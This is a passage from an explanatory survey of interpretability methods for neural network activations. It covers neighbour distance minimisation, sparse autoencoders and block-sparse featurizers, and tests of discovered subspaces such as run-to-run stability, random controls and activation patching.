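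### Neighbour distances and independence

The loss also has a looser justification that doesn't require exclusive features. *Total correlation* is the sum of the subspaces' entropies minus the entropy of the whole space, and it is zero when the subspaces are independent. If each corner of the square is equally likely, each original coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit and the whole space has 2 bits, so the total correlation is 0. Each rotated coordinate takes three values, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The whole space still has 2 bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

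Points with close neighbours have low entropy, so shorter neighbour distances suggest a lower total correlation, which is also the objective of Szabó and colleagues. The link is only heuristic, because the standard entropy estimator averages the logarithm of the distance, while NDM averages the distance itself. Huang and Hahn tried adding the logarithm, but it didn't help.

Like independent component analysis, NDM can't find axes in a round Gaussian cloud, where every rotation gives the same distances.

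### Merging subspaces

R can't determine how many subspaces there should be. NDM therefore starts with many small subspaces of equal size and merges some of them during training. At regular intervals, it estimates the *mutual information* between each pair, which measures how much one subspace reveals about the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions, since larger subspaces can share more information. It merges pairs for which the result is above a threshold, and continues training until no pair is above it.

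In a toy network with four groups of features, the starting subspaces had two dimensions each. After training, two pairs of subspaces had normalised mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, and all other pairs were below 0.03. With a threshold of 0.04, the method correctly merged those two pairs and no others.

The network with 40 features in 12 dimensions ended with two six-dimensional subspaces, each containing one group of features. Larger networks gave less exact results. With 400 features in four groups, NDM returned five subspaces, one of which had only two dimensions. Huang and Hahn attribute such errors mainly to R getting stuck, not to the merging.

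For a real model, nobody knows the right number of subspaces, and the number found depends strongly on the threshold. In four layers of GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.02 gave 5 to 9 subspaces per layer, while a threshold of 0.05 gave 10 to 19.

### Five tests in GPT-2

The five GPT-2 tests use two simple tasks. Earlier research had traced how information moves through GPT-2 Small's layers during both. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

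Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time, using activations from a sentence where only the information under test was different. To measure how much of the effect came from just one or a few subspaces, they used the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. If Δᵢ is the effect of patching subspace i, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

Four subspaces with effects of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give G = 0. Effects of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.375, and effects of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75, the maximum for four subspaces. With more subspaces, the maximum gets closer to 1.

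A partition could get a high score by putting almost everything in one huge subspace. Huang and Hahn therefore also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The table shows the average of the three coefficients for each test. "Clustered features" are subspaces built from groups of similar sparse autoencoder directions.

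| Information | Random rotation | Better PCA version | Clustered features | NDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The repeated name, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
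| Average | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The result for the previous token is very clear, since patching one subspace changed the difference between the two names' scores by 3.60 and the next largest effect was 0.03. The layer 8 results are less convincing, because when they were not divided by dimension or variance, clustered features did better than NDM on both tests, with 0.74 against 0.50 for the repeated name.

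The average of 0.71 is also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings and reported the one that scored best on these five tests. The median setting scored 0.63 and the worst 0.52. But the advantage over the alternatives doesn't depend on picking one lucky setting, since all 24 beat PCA and 22 beat the clustered features, whose score of 0.56 was also the best of several settings.

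The choice of text mattered too. The 0.71 came from activations on MiniPile, a small and varied collection. Activations on OpenWebText, which is closer to GPT-2's training data, gave 0.61 with the same settings. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater variety explains the difference.

Running independent component analysis and then grouping the components would be a simple, natural baseline for NDM, but it is missing from the comparison. Szabó and colleagues proved that this method solves the whole problem under certain conditions, and they note that it sometimes gave better results than more general algorithms.

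### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took one activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction *within the subspace*. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. For the token "a" in a sentence about software licences, the matches in one subspace were other uses of "a", and in another they were tokens that followed "under". In a third they were tokens at around position 118 in the text, and in a fourth they came from passages about licences and permissions.

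They did this for all 11 subspaces after the fifth layer:

| Apparent content | Subspaces | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens | 5 | 512 |
| Whether the current token is a repetition | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

The partition is still coarse, since two thirds of the space has roughly the same description. The subspaces' meanings were mostly consistent between texts. One exception was the repetition subspace, which reflected repetition only when a relatively uncommon token had occurred before, and otherwise reflected the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that reflecting the current token could be a default state of the variable, or that NDM had failed to separate two variables.

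In a later layer, four of the 13 subspaces had no clear meaning. Such subspaces can still affect the model's output. One subspace in layer 8 was very hard to interpret because its activations almost all pointed the same way, yet patching it had the largest effect in the test of the repeated name's position.

### Remembered facts and facts from the context

No equally detailed accounts existed of what passes through each layer of larger models, so Huang and Hahn created a conflict between the model's memory and the context. A typical prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked the model to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model could answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the context.

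They made two altered versions of the prompt. One replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name, which removes the remembered fact but leaves the copying intact. The other replaces only the first mention, which disrupts the copying because the name in the last sentence no longer matches an earlier one. They then patched single subspaces with activations from each altered prompt.

Before patching, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompt with two invented names raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the prompt with one invented name did not change how often the model gave the remembered answer. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mainly affected one source. With PCA or random subspaces, the two kinds of patching tended to have correlated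 effects.

This doesn't show that one subspace stores remembered facts and another stores the context. The copying subspace might instead contain the name the model uses to look up the answer, or a signal that the name has occurred before. Huang and Hahn therefore claim only that the subspaces *mediate* the two processes. They selected the layer using preliminary patching experiments and chose the best of several training settings, so the result shows that such a separation can be found but doesn't show how often it occurs.

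### Subspaces as variables of a circuit

A *circuit* describes how parts of a network work together on a task. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features depend on the input, because different features are active for different texts. If the previous token changes from "John" to "Mary", one feature switches off and another switches on. Patching only the "Mary" feature would leave the "John" feature active, so the activation would represent both names. Patching a subspace that encodes the previous token replaces one name with the other in a single step.

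The subspaces are also the same for every input. In principle, researchers could compare them with each attention head's weights to see which subspaces the head reads from and writes to. Connecting the subspaces across layers would give one circuit for all inputs, much like a program with named variables. Huang and Hahn propose this as future work.

### Do models store variables in orthogonal subspaces?

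In classical independent subspace analysis, whitening makes the subspaces orthogonal. NDM has no whitening step, so it assumes that the model itself stores its variables in orthogonal subspaces. NDM always returns orthogonal subspaces, so their orthogonality isn't evidence for this assumption. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) removes one part of the activation at a time, starting with the direction of the token that the model predicts. Its four parts are also orthogonal by construction, so they don't provide evidence that the model stores its variables this way either.

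Better evidence comes from networks trained on data with known variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes. Each token combined one symbol from every process, but nothing in the data marked this division. Tracking all combinations of the processes' states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only ten, two per process.

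After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, although the network had 120 available. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly orthogonal. Replacing some tokens with random ones made the processes' states dependent and made tracking them separately less accurate, but the networks still started with separate subspaces. When many tokens were replaced, the networks later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

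This supports the premise of NDM but doesn't test the method, because Shai and colleagues found the subspaces by varying one known process at a time. They call for unsupervised tools that could find such subspaces without knowing the processes in advance. Their networks were also tiny and trained on artificial data, whereas a large language model may have far more variables than can fit at right angles to each other. In one of Huang and Hahn's toy networks, four groups of features had to share ten dimensions, and two of the groups overlapped.

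A network can also represent variables in orthogonal subspaces when the variables are not independent. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues made each process depend on those before it, so that their states were correlated, and the network still represented them separately. NDM merges subspaces with high mutual information, so it could join variables that a model keeps apart. Huang and Hahn expect this for a city's country and continent, since the country almost always determines the continent.

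### Size and cost

NDM started with subspaces of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and never split them, so it could return at most 24 subspaces in that model's 768 dimensions. A property that needs only one or two dimensions, as sentiment might, would have to share its subspace with something else. Huang and Hahn also tried repeatedly splitting the space, which gives a tree of coarse and fine subspaces. In preliminary tests, this took longer to train and did no better.

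Training took about two hours per layer for GPT-2 on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and about eight hours per layer for the two larger models. The largest has only about two billion parameters. Models bigger than that have wider activations, and close neighbours become harder to find as subspaces grow, so the method may need many more activations to work as well on them. Huang and Hahn got their best GPT-2 results with the largest search they tried, which looked for each neighbour among about 410,000 activations.

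## Sparse dictionaries, from single directions to blocks

Neighbour distance minimisation can't return more orthogonal subspaces than the activation space has dimensions, but a model with superposition stores more features than that. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because their dictionary directions don't have to be orthogonal.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes one number for each direction in the dictionary, z = ReLU(xW + b), where x is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder uses these numbers as weights and adds up the directions, x̂ = zD, where each row of D is one direction. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

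‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R(z) penalises codes that use many directions.

Ideally, R(z) would count the nonzero entries of z, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The standard sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of the entries instead, which also shrinks the entries that stay nonzero. If a feature has a true strength of 5 and λ = 2, minimising (5 − z)² + 2z gives z = 4.

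The TopK type avoids this by keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to 0. With k = 2 and encoder outputs of 3.1, 0.2, 0 and 2.0, the reconstruction is 3.1 times the first direction plus 2.0 times the fourth. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to 0. A direction that never makes the top k gets no training signal, so many implementations also train the next-highest directions to reconstruct what the selected ones missed.

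Researchers still have to choose the dictionary size and the number of active directions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They used dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 directions, mostly with 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. In the TopK type with the smaller dictionary, increasing the active directions from 64 to 256 raised the variance explained only from 85.2% to 86.2%. Doubling the dictionary at 128 active directions lowered it slightly, from 86.1% to 84.8%. Reconstruction error therefore gave little reason to prefer one setting to another.

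### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

The settings change which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents some property as a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder can use only one direction per activation. The average squared error is 0.064 with seven evenly spaced directions, 0.017 with 14, and 0.004 with 28. The error keeps falling as directions are added, so the dictionary is never complete at any size. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

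Sparsity can also stop a feature from activating on some inputs where it applies. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction a and the word "short" along a direction b, at right angles to a. For "short", both have strength 1, so a dictionary containing a and b needs two active features. A dictionary with (a + b)/√2 in place of b reconstructs the activation exactly with only one, at strength √2. The sparsity rule therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with S" feature is off for "short".

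Chanin and colleagues studied this problem, called *feature absorption*, in 2024. It is easy to overlook because every word that activates the feature starts with S. To notice it, a researcher would have to check words starting with S that don't activate the feature.

In 2025, Leask and colleagues reported that dictionaries of different sizes give different units. A dictionary is therefore better treated as a description at a chosen level of detail than as a list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose also found that most features didn't recur when only the random initialization changed.

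### Grouping similar directions

Engels and colleagues used splitting to find subspaces. If a dictionary had only two directions for a two-dimensional feature, both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary is more likely to learn many directions in the same plane, and neighbouring ones will be similar.

The method links every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a candidate subspace. Engels and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, another way to group the directions by similarity. For each group, they reconstructed activations from the group's features alone, ignored activations where none of these features was active, and ran PCA on the remaining reconstructions.

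If seven directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while directions three steps apart have −0.90. A similarity threshold of 0.5 still puts all seven in one group, because each direction links to the next.

A person can then look for circles by eye, or use two tests to search for features that don't reduce to simpler parts. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of a plane. A round Gaussian cloud scores 0. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the mutual information is high at every rotation. Despite the name, a high score means the feature is *not* separable.

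The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fall within a thin band around any straight line. Two features on perpendicular axes that are each active half the time, but never together, score about 0.5, because half the points lie on each axis. Seven equally common points on a circle score 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two of them. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

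This method found the circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 looked less reducible than typical clusters on both tests, but its circle was in the second and third principal components, so a plot of the first two could have missed it. The tests also can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points on a circle, a distinction Gupta and colleagues later investigated.

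### Three ways to represent a curved shape

Grouping dictionary directions by similarity works only if the directions that cover a shape are similar to each other. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept manifold, a curved shape that activations trace as a property varies.

| Regime | Features for the whole shape | Features active at one point | Relation between two features |
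|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | The whole group | Active together |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many | Several, partly shared with nearby points | Mixed |

Compact capture is the easiest to interpret, because the same few features act as coordinates for the entire shape. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder achieves it if the dictionary contains directions that span the shape's subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two directions are too similar. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. Seven directions around a circle violate this condition.

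They first tested the idea on artificial activations. Each was the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. As the number of active directions rose from 3 to 25, the sparse autoencoders went from shattering to capture to dilution. Capture was best with about four active directions.

Dilution occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding more features kept improving the reconstruction of each shape well beyond the number of dimensions the shape needed. For calendar years, most of the sparse autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

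Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives a temperature example in its companion post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One feature was labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end of the scale, had a label about extreme heat. Someone who read the labels separately could understand each one and still miss that the model has a temperature scale.

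Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why steering with a single feature is often unreliable. If the feature points to one part of a curve, increasing it moves the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### Grouping features by when they are active

Dilution makes the similarity between directions a poor guide to grouping features. Features for distant parts of a shape may point in very different directions, and even when a few directions span the whole shape, they may be nearly orthogonal. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features are active at the same time.

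Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because a feature that is almost always active coincides with everything, and two unrelated features may coincide because they share a topic. To separate these effects, Bhalla and colleagues used the *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

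exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between i and j. With only two features, J is a quarter of the logarithm of (both active × neither active)/(only first × only second). In the following examples, each feature is active 10% of the time.

| Relation | Both active | Only first | Only second | Neither | J |
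|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| Usually together | 8% | 2% | 2% | 88% | 1.29 |
| Nearly exclusive | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 80.1% | −0.63 |

With more features, J is the relation between two features that remains after accounting for all the others. For example, features for goalkeepers and referees may be active together only because both occur in texts about football. Their coupling should be close to 0 if the dictionary has a football feature, but without one the model can't correct for the shared topic.

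The method fits the model by predicting each feature from all the others, because computing the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern of activity. It then links features by the absolute value of J, so features that exclude each other can end up in the same group. This matters for shattering, where the features for Monday and Tuesday belong together because they are never active at the same point. Finally, the method finds the groups with a standard community-detection algorithm and uses PCA to check that each is low-dimensional.

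Detecting exclusion takes a lot of data. If 64 of 32,768 features are active on each token, two features of average frequency will both be active by chance on only about four tokens in a million. In a much smaller sample, finding no overlap is very weak evidence that two features exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. They chose these features using labels, so they knew the right grouping. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions and correlation between the features' strengths both failed. This supports grouping by joint activity, but nine features are too few to show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity.

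On a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, the full method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, encoding the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The paper still calls grouping after training a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the couplings less clear. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) say they tried similar analyses on their own dictionaries for image models "without great success".

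### Learning the groups during training

A block-sparse featurizer fixes the groups before training, so shapes don't have to be reassembled afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code z into blocks of b numbers, each with its own b directions in the dictionary. The method keeps all the coordinates of the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the other blocks to 0.

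Suppose k = 1, block A has the code (3, 4) and block B has (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so the method selects A and keeps both of its coordinates. The code stays at an angle of 53°, which could represent a particular weekday or orientation. Keeping only A's largest coordinate would leave (0, 4) and change the angle to 90°. An ordinary TopK rule with one active direction would discard A, because B's 4.5 is larger than either of A's coordinates.

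Selecting by length also makes the choice of axes within a block irrelevant. Rotating A's axes by 53° changes its code to (5, 0) but leaves its length at 5. The ordinary TopK rule would now select A instead of B, although the activation has not changed.

Fel and colleagues tested three variants:

- The *vanilla* variant learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k longest blocks.
- The *Grassmannian* variant also keeps the k longest blocks, but makes the directions within each block orthonormal and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, apart from one learned scale factor.
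- The *group lasso* variant has no fixed k. It subtracts a learned threshold from each block's length and drops blocks that would fall below 0, with a penalty on the total length. With a threshold of 1, (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which is shorter but still at 53°.

None of them uses ReLU, because two coordinates that can't be negative would cover only a quarter of a plane.

On synthetic data made by adding known shapes together, one block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of its matching shape on average, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The mixture of factor analysers reached 38%, because it assigns each activation to one region instead of adding several contributions. The data exactly satisfy the assumption behind block sparsity, so the result shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but does not show whether it holds in real models.

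### Do blocks describe activations better?

Reconstruction error can't determine the best block size, because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues instead compared *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. It counts the bits for the identities of the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

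Identifying which directions are active takes far fewer bits when they are grouped into blocks. For example, identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block contains three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually, out of 24,576, takes about 497 bits.

For activations from the image model DINOv3, Grassmannian blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions when the code had to preserve 80% of the variance. The best size was one to three dimensions for the vanilla variant, a range that includes single directions, and larger for group lasso. Differences near the best size were small, so Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any specific block size.

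The comparison also holds the number of units fixed, so a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as the dictionary of single directions it is compared with. Some of the blocks' advantage may come from this extra capacity.

### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

A block can use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, roughly the total variance of a block's codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction. It is 1 if the codes lie on a line and 3 if they spread equally in three directions. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off at about 3, even when each block had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues report in their post that few blocks exceeded 4, and conclude that most visual concepts in these models have two to four dimensions.

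This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. The paper also reports the *effective rank*, which gives weak directions more weight than the stable rank does. With 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was roughly ten for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants (about 60 to 66% of the available dimensions) and less than three for group lasso (about 17%). A low stable rank suggests that a few directions are much stronger than the others, but the concept may still use the weaker ones.

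The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier research found neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, but these ranges have gaps between them. Sparse autoencoders fill most of the gaps but still use a separate feature for each small range. One 16-dimensional Grassmannian block stayed active at every orientation and represented the whole curve family as one connected shape.

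As a curve's orientation θ goes through 360°, the block's output traces a closed loop, a sum of harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once, like (cos θ, sin θ), and the second goes round twice, like (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic is the same for orientations 180° apart, which may explain why some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180°.

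Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could have produced the higher ones. They gave the same block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic and noise. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for just 0.04% of the variance, so the original higher harmonics are very unlikely to come from noise or from the block itself.

This block also shows how the stable rank can understate the number of dimensions. If each harmonic divides its variance evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest dimension has 29.5% of the total, which gives a stable rank of about 3.4, even though the first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions.

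Finding a block for a particular property can require known values of that property, even when training used no labels. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and used the sun's known position to rank thousands of DINOv3's blocks by how closely their outputs followed the light. One block tracked brightness and another tracked shadow across all the objects.

### When blocks split too

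Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested the Grassmannian variant on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, four of them active at a time. They matched each feature to one block or to a group of directions from a sparse autoencoder, and measured how much of the feature's variance that block or group explained.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
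| Sparse autoencoder, single directions | 36% | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder, better grouping method | 65% | 59% |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 77% | 77% |

Grouping after training closed most of the gap when the features were independent. It did worse when they were correlated, because features that often occur together can look like parts of one shape. The correlation did not affect the block-sparse featurizer.

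However, some features still split, usually between two blocks that represented nearly orthogonal parts of the same shape. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, even when there were as many blocks as features. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that two blocks start learning the same feature early in training and then specialise in different parts of it, though they don't fully understand why.

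Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps beyond a threshold with one already accepted. The two overlapping blocks take turns representing the feature, which pushes each to learn all of it. If their overlap grows past a second threshold, the block that has been accepted more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of curved shapes recovered well from 77% to 90%. The thresholds came from observing splits in the same kind of artificial data, so they may not suit real activations.

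Fixed block sizes cause a different problem, because a three-dimensional block sometimes represented up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the larger blocks tended to have longer codes, so they were selected too often. When they divided each code's length by the square root of the block's size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead. Two other selection rules also failed. A better assignment of features to blocks would have lowered the loss, but once a block had started learning a feature, training couldn't move that feature to a block of the right size.

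They also trained blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They found blocks for properties such as colour, position and orientation in artificial images, and removing blocks affected the corresponding features. But most features were split across blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. They describe these experiments only briefly, but the results suggest that researchers may still have to group blocks after training, much as they group the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

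### Blocks and language models

The language model shapes described above came from grouping dictionary features after training, while the block experiments on trained models all used image representations. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would be a poor match, because the structure may be hierarchical or change over time.

They mention other featurizers with multi-dimensional units for language models. One, SMixAE, explained about 71% of the variance per shape in their artificial test. Allowing negative codes and selecting whole blocks by length raised this to about 85%, so the block rule may be useful as part of another method.

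Choosing a block size for language could also be difficult, because blocks large enough for the weekday circle could merge several one-dimensional properties.

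## Testing whether a discovered subspace is real

A search for subspaces will return something even if the activations contain nothing of interest, just as k-means returns k clusters for evenly spread points. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest labels. Repeating the search and comparing the result with random controls require no labels. Patching requires pairs of inputs that differ in a known property. Checking that the subspace affects only that property also requires labels for other properties.

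### Repeating the search

The simplest test is to train the sparse autoencoder again, changing only its random initialization. Sparse autoencoders list their features in an arbitrary order, so researchers first have to match the features in the two resulting dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with exactly one feature in the other dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

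By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 directions for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. As more dictionaries were trained, the share of features with a counterpart in at least one other dictionary rose slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training, but fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per activation.

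A feature can have this problem even when its description is convincing. One feature seemed to represent definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurs across runs. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. About 8% of features were still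 unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

An unstable feature can still belong to a stable subspace. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and another finds (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same subspace, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none of the features counts as shared.

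Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it applies to every unstable feature in a real model.

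Comparing whole subspaces is better than comparing their individual basis vectors. Their overlap is the sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂ divided by k, where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the two k-dimensional subspaces. A result close to k/d is a failure, because two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space would overlap that much on average.

Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. On Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per activation, 56% with 128 and only 3.4% with 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even of the rest, only about 16% were stable.

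With 64 active features, a classifier using six statistics from one run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a feature's frequency alone. The most useful statistic was the similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the matches weren't just accidents caused by crowding. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics, so it needs checking on each new family of models.

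All three studies used the same data in the same order for every run, which probably makes features easier to match. Changing the data is a separate and often harder test. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT from 1,172 speakers instead of 40, it worked only slightly better on new speakers. PCA has no random start and always gives the same result on the same activations, so repeating it is useful only with different data.

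### Random subspaces and untrained networks

Even a random subspace contains some information. On average, a random 192-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains a quarter of a vector's squared length. Naowarat and colleagues recovered a fair amount of information about speech sounds from random subspaces of HuBERT, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a subspace is special.

The control should be a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the discovered one, and it should go through the same procedure. Huang and Hahn did this in their GPT-2 tests by using a random rotation with the same subspace sizes that NDM had found. If researchers report the best of 20 settings, they should compare it with the best of 20 random subspaces. The discovered subspace fails the test if it does no better than the control.

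Researchers can test whether the results depend on what the network learned, which a random subspace can't show, by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and repeating the whole search. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones, and automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as highly.

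Even a network with random weights gives the same word similar activations in different texts, so a dictionary can have a feature for that word without the network having learned anything about its meaning. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely including random networks as a baseline.

If trained and random networks get the same score, the score isn't evidence of learned structure, although the trained network may still contain some. Another measure may distinguish the two networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a random GPT-2, feature descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

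### Patching a subspace

The next test is whether the model uses the subspace. If h is the activation for one input and h_source is the activation for another, patching replaces h with

h′ = h + P(h_source − h),

where P is the projection onto the subspace. For example, if h = (1, 5, 2), h_source = (4, 7, 0) and the subspace is the first axis, then h′ = (4, 5, 2). If the inputs differ in one property and the subspace represents it, the output should change as if only that property had changed.

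In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used the GPT-2 task from the NDM tests, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The model uses a signal for which name came first. To test a candidate direction for this signal, they patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model answer "John".

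They measured the effect as the percentage by which patching reduced the difference between the two names' scores. This difference averages about 3.5 before patching, which makes the right name e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as probable as the wrong one. If patching reduces it to 1.75, the effect is 50%, and if patching reduces it to −0.7, the effect is 120% and the wrong name becomes more probable. Another measure, *interchange accuracy*, is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes as intended.

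*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses patching to find subspaces as well as to test them. It adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until patching produces the intended output. The intended outputs work as labels, so the method is supervised.

Patching a subspace can give misleading results whether or not it changes the model's output. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the subspace, but it might also store the same information elsewhere, or later parts of the network might compensate.

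### The patching illusion

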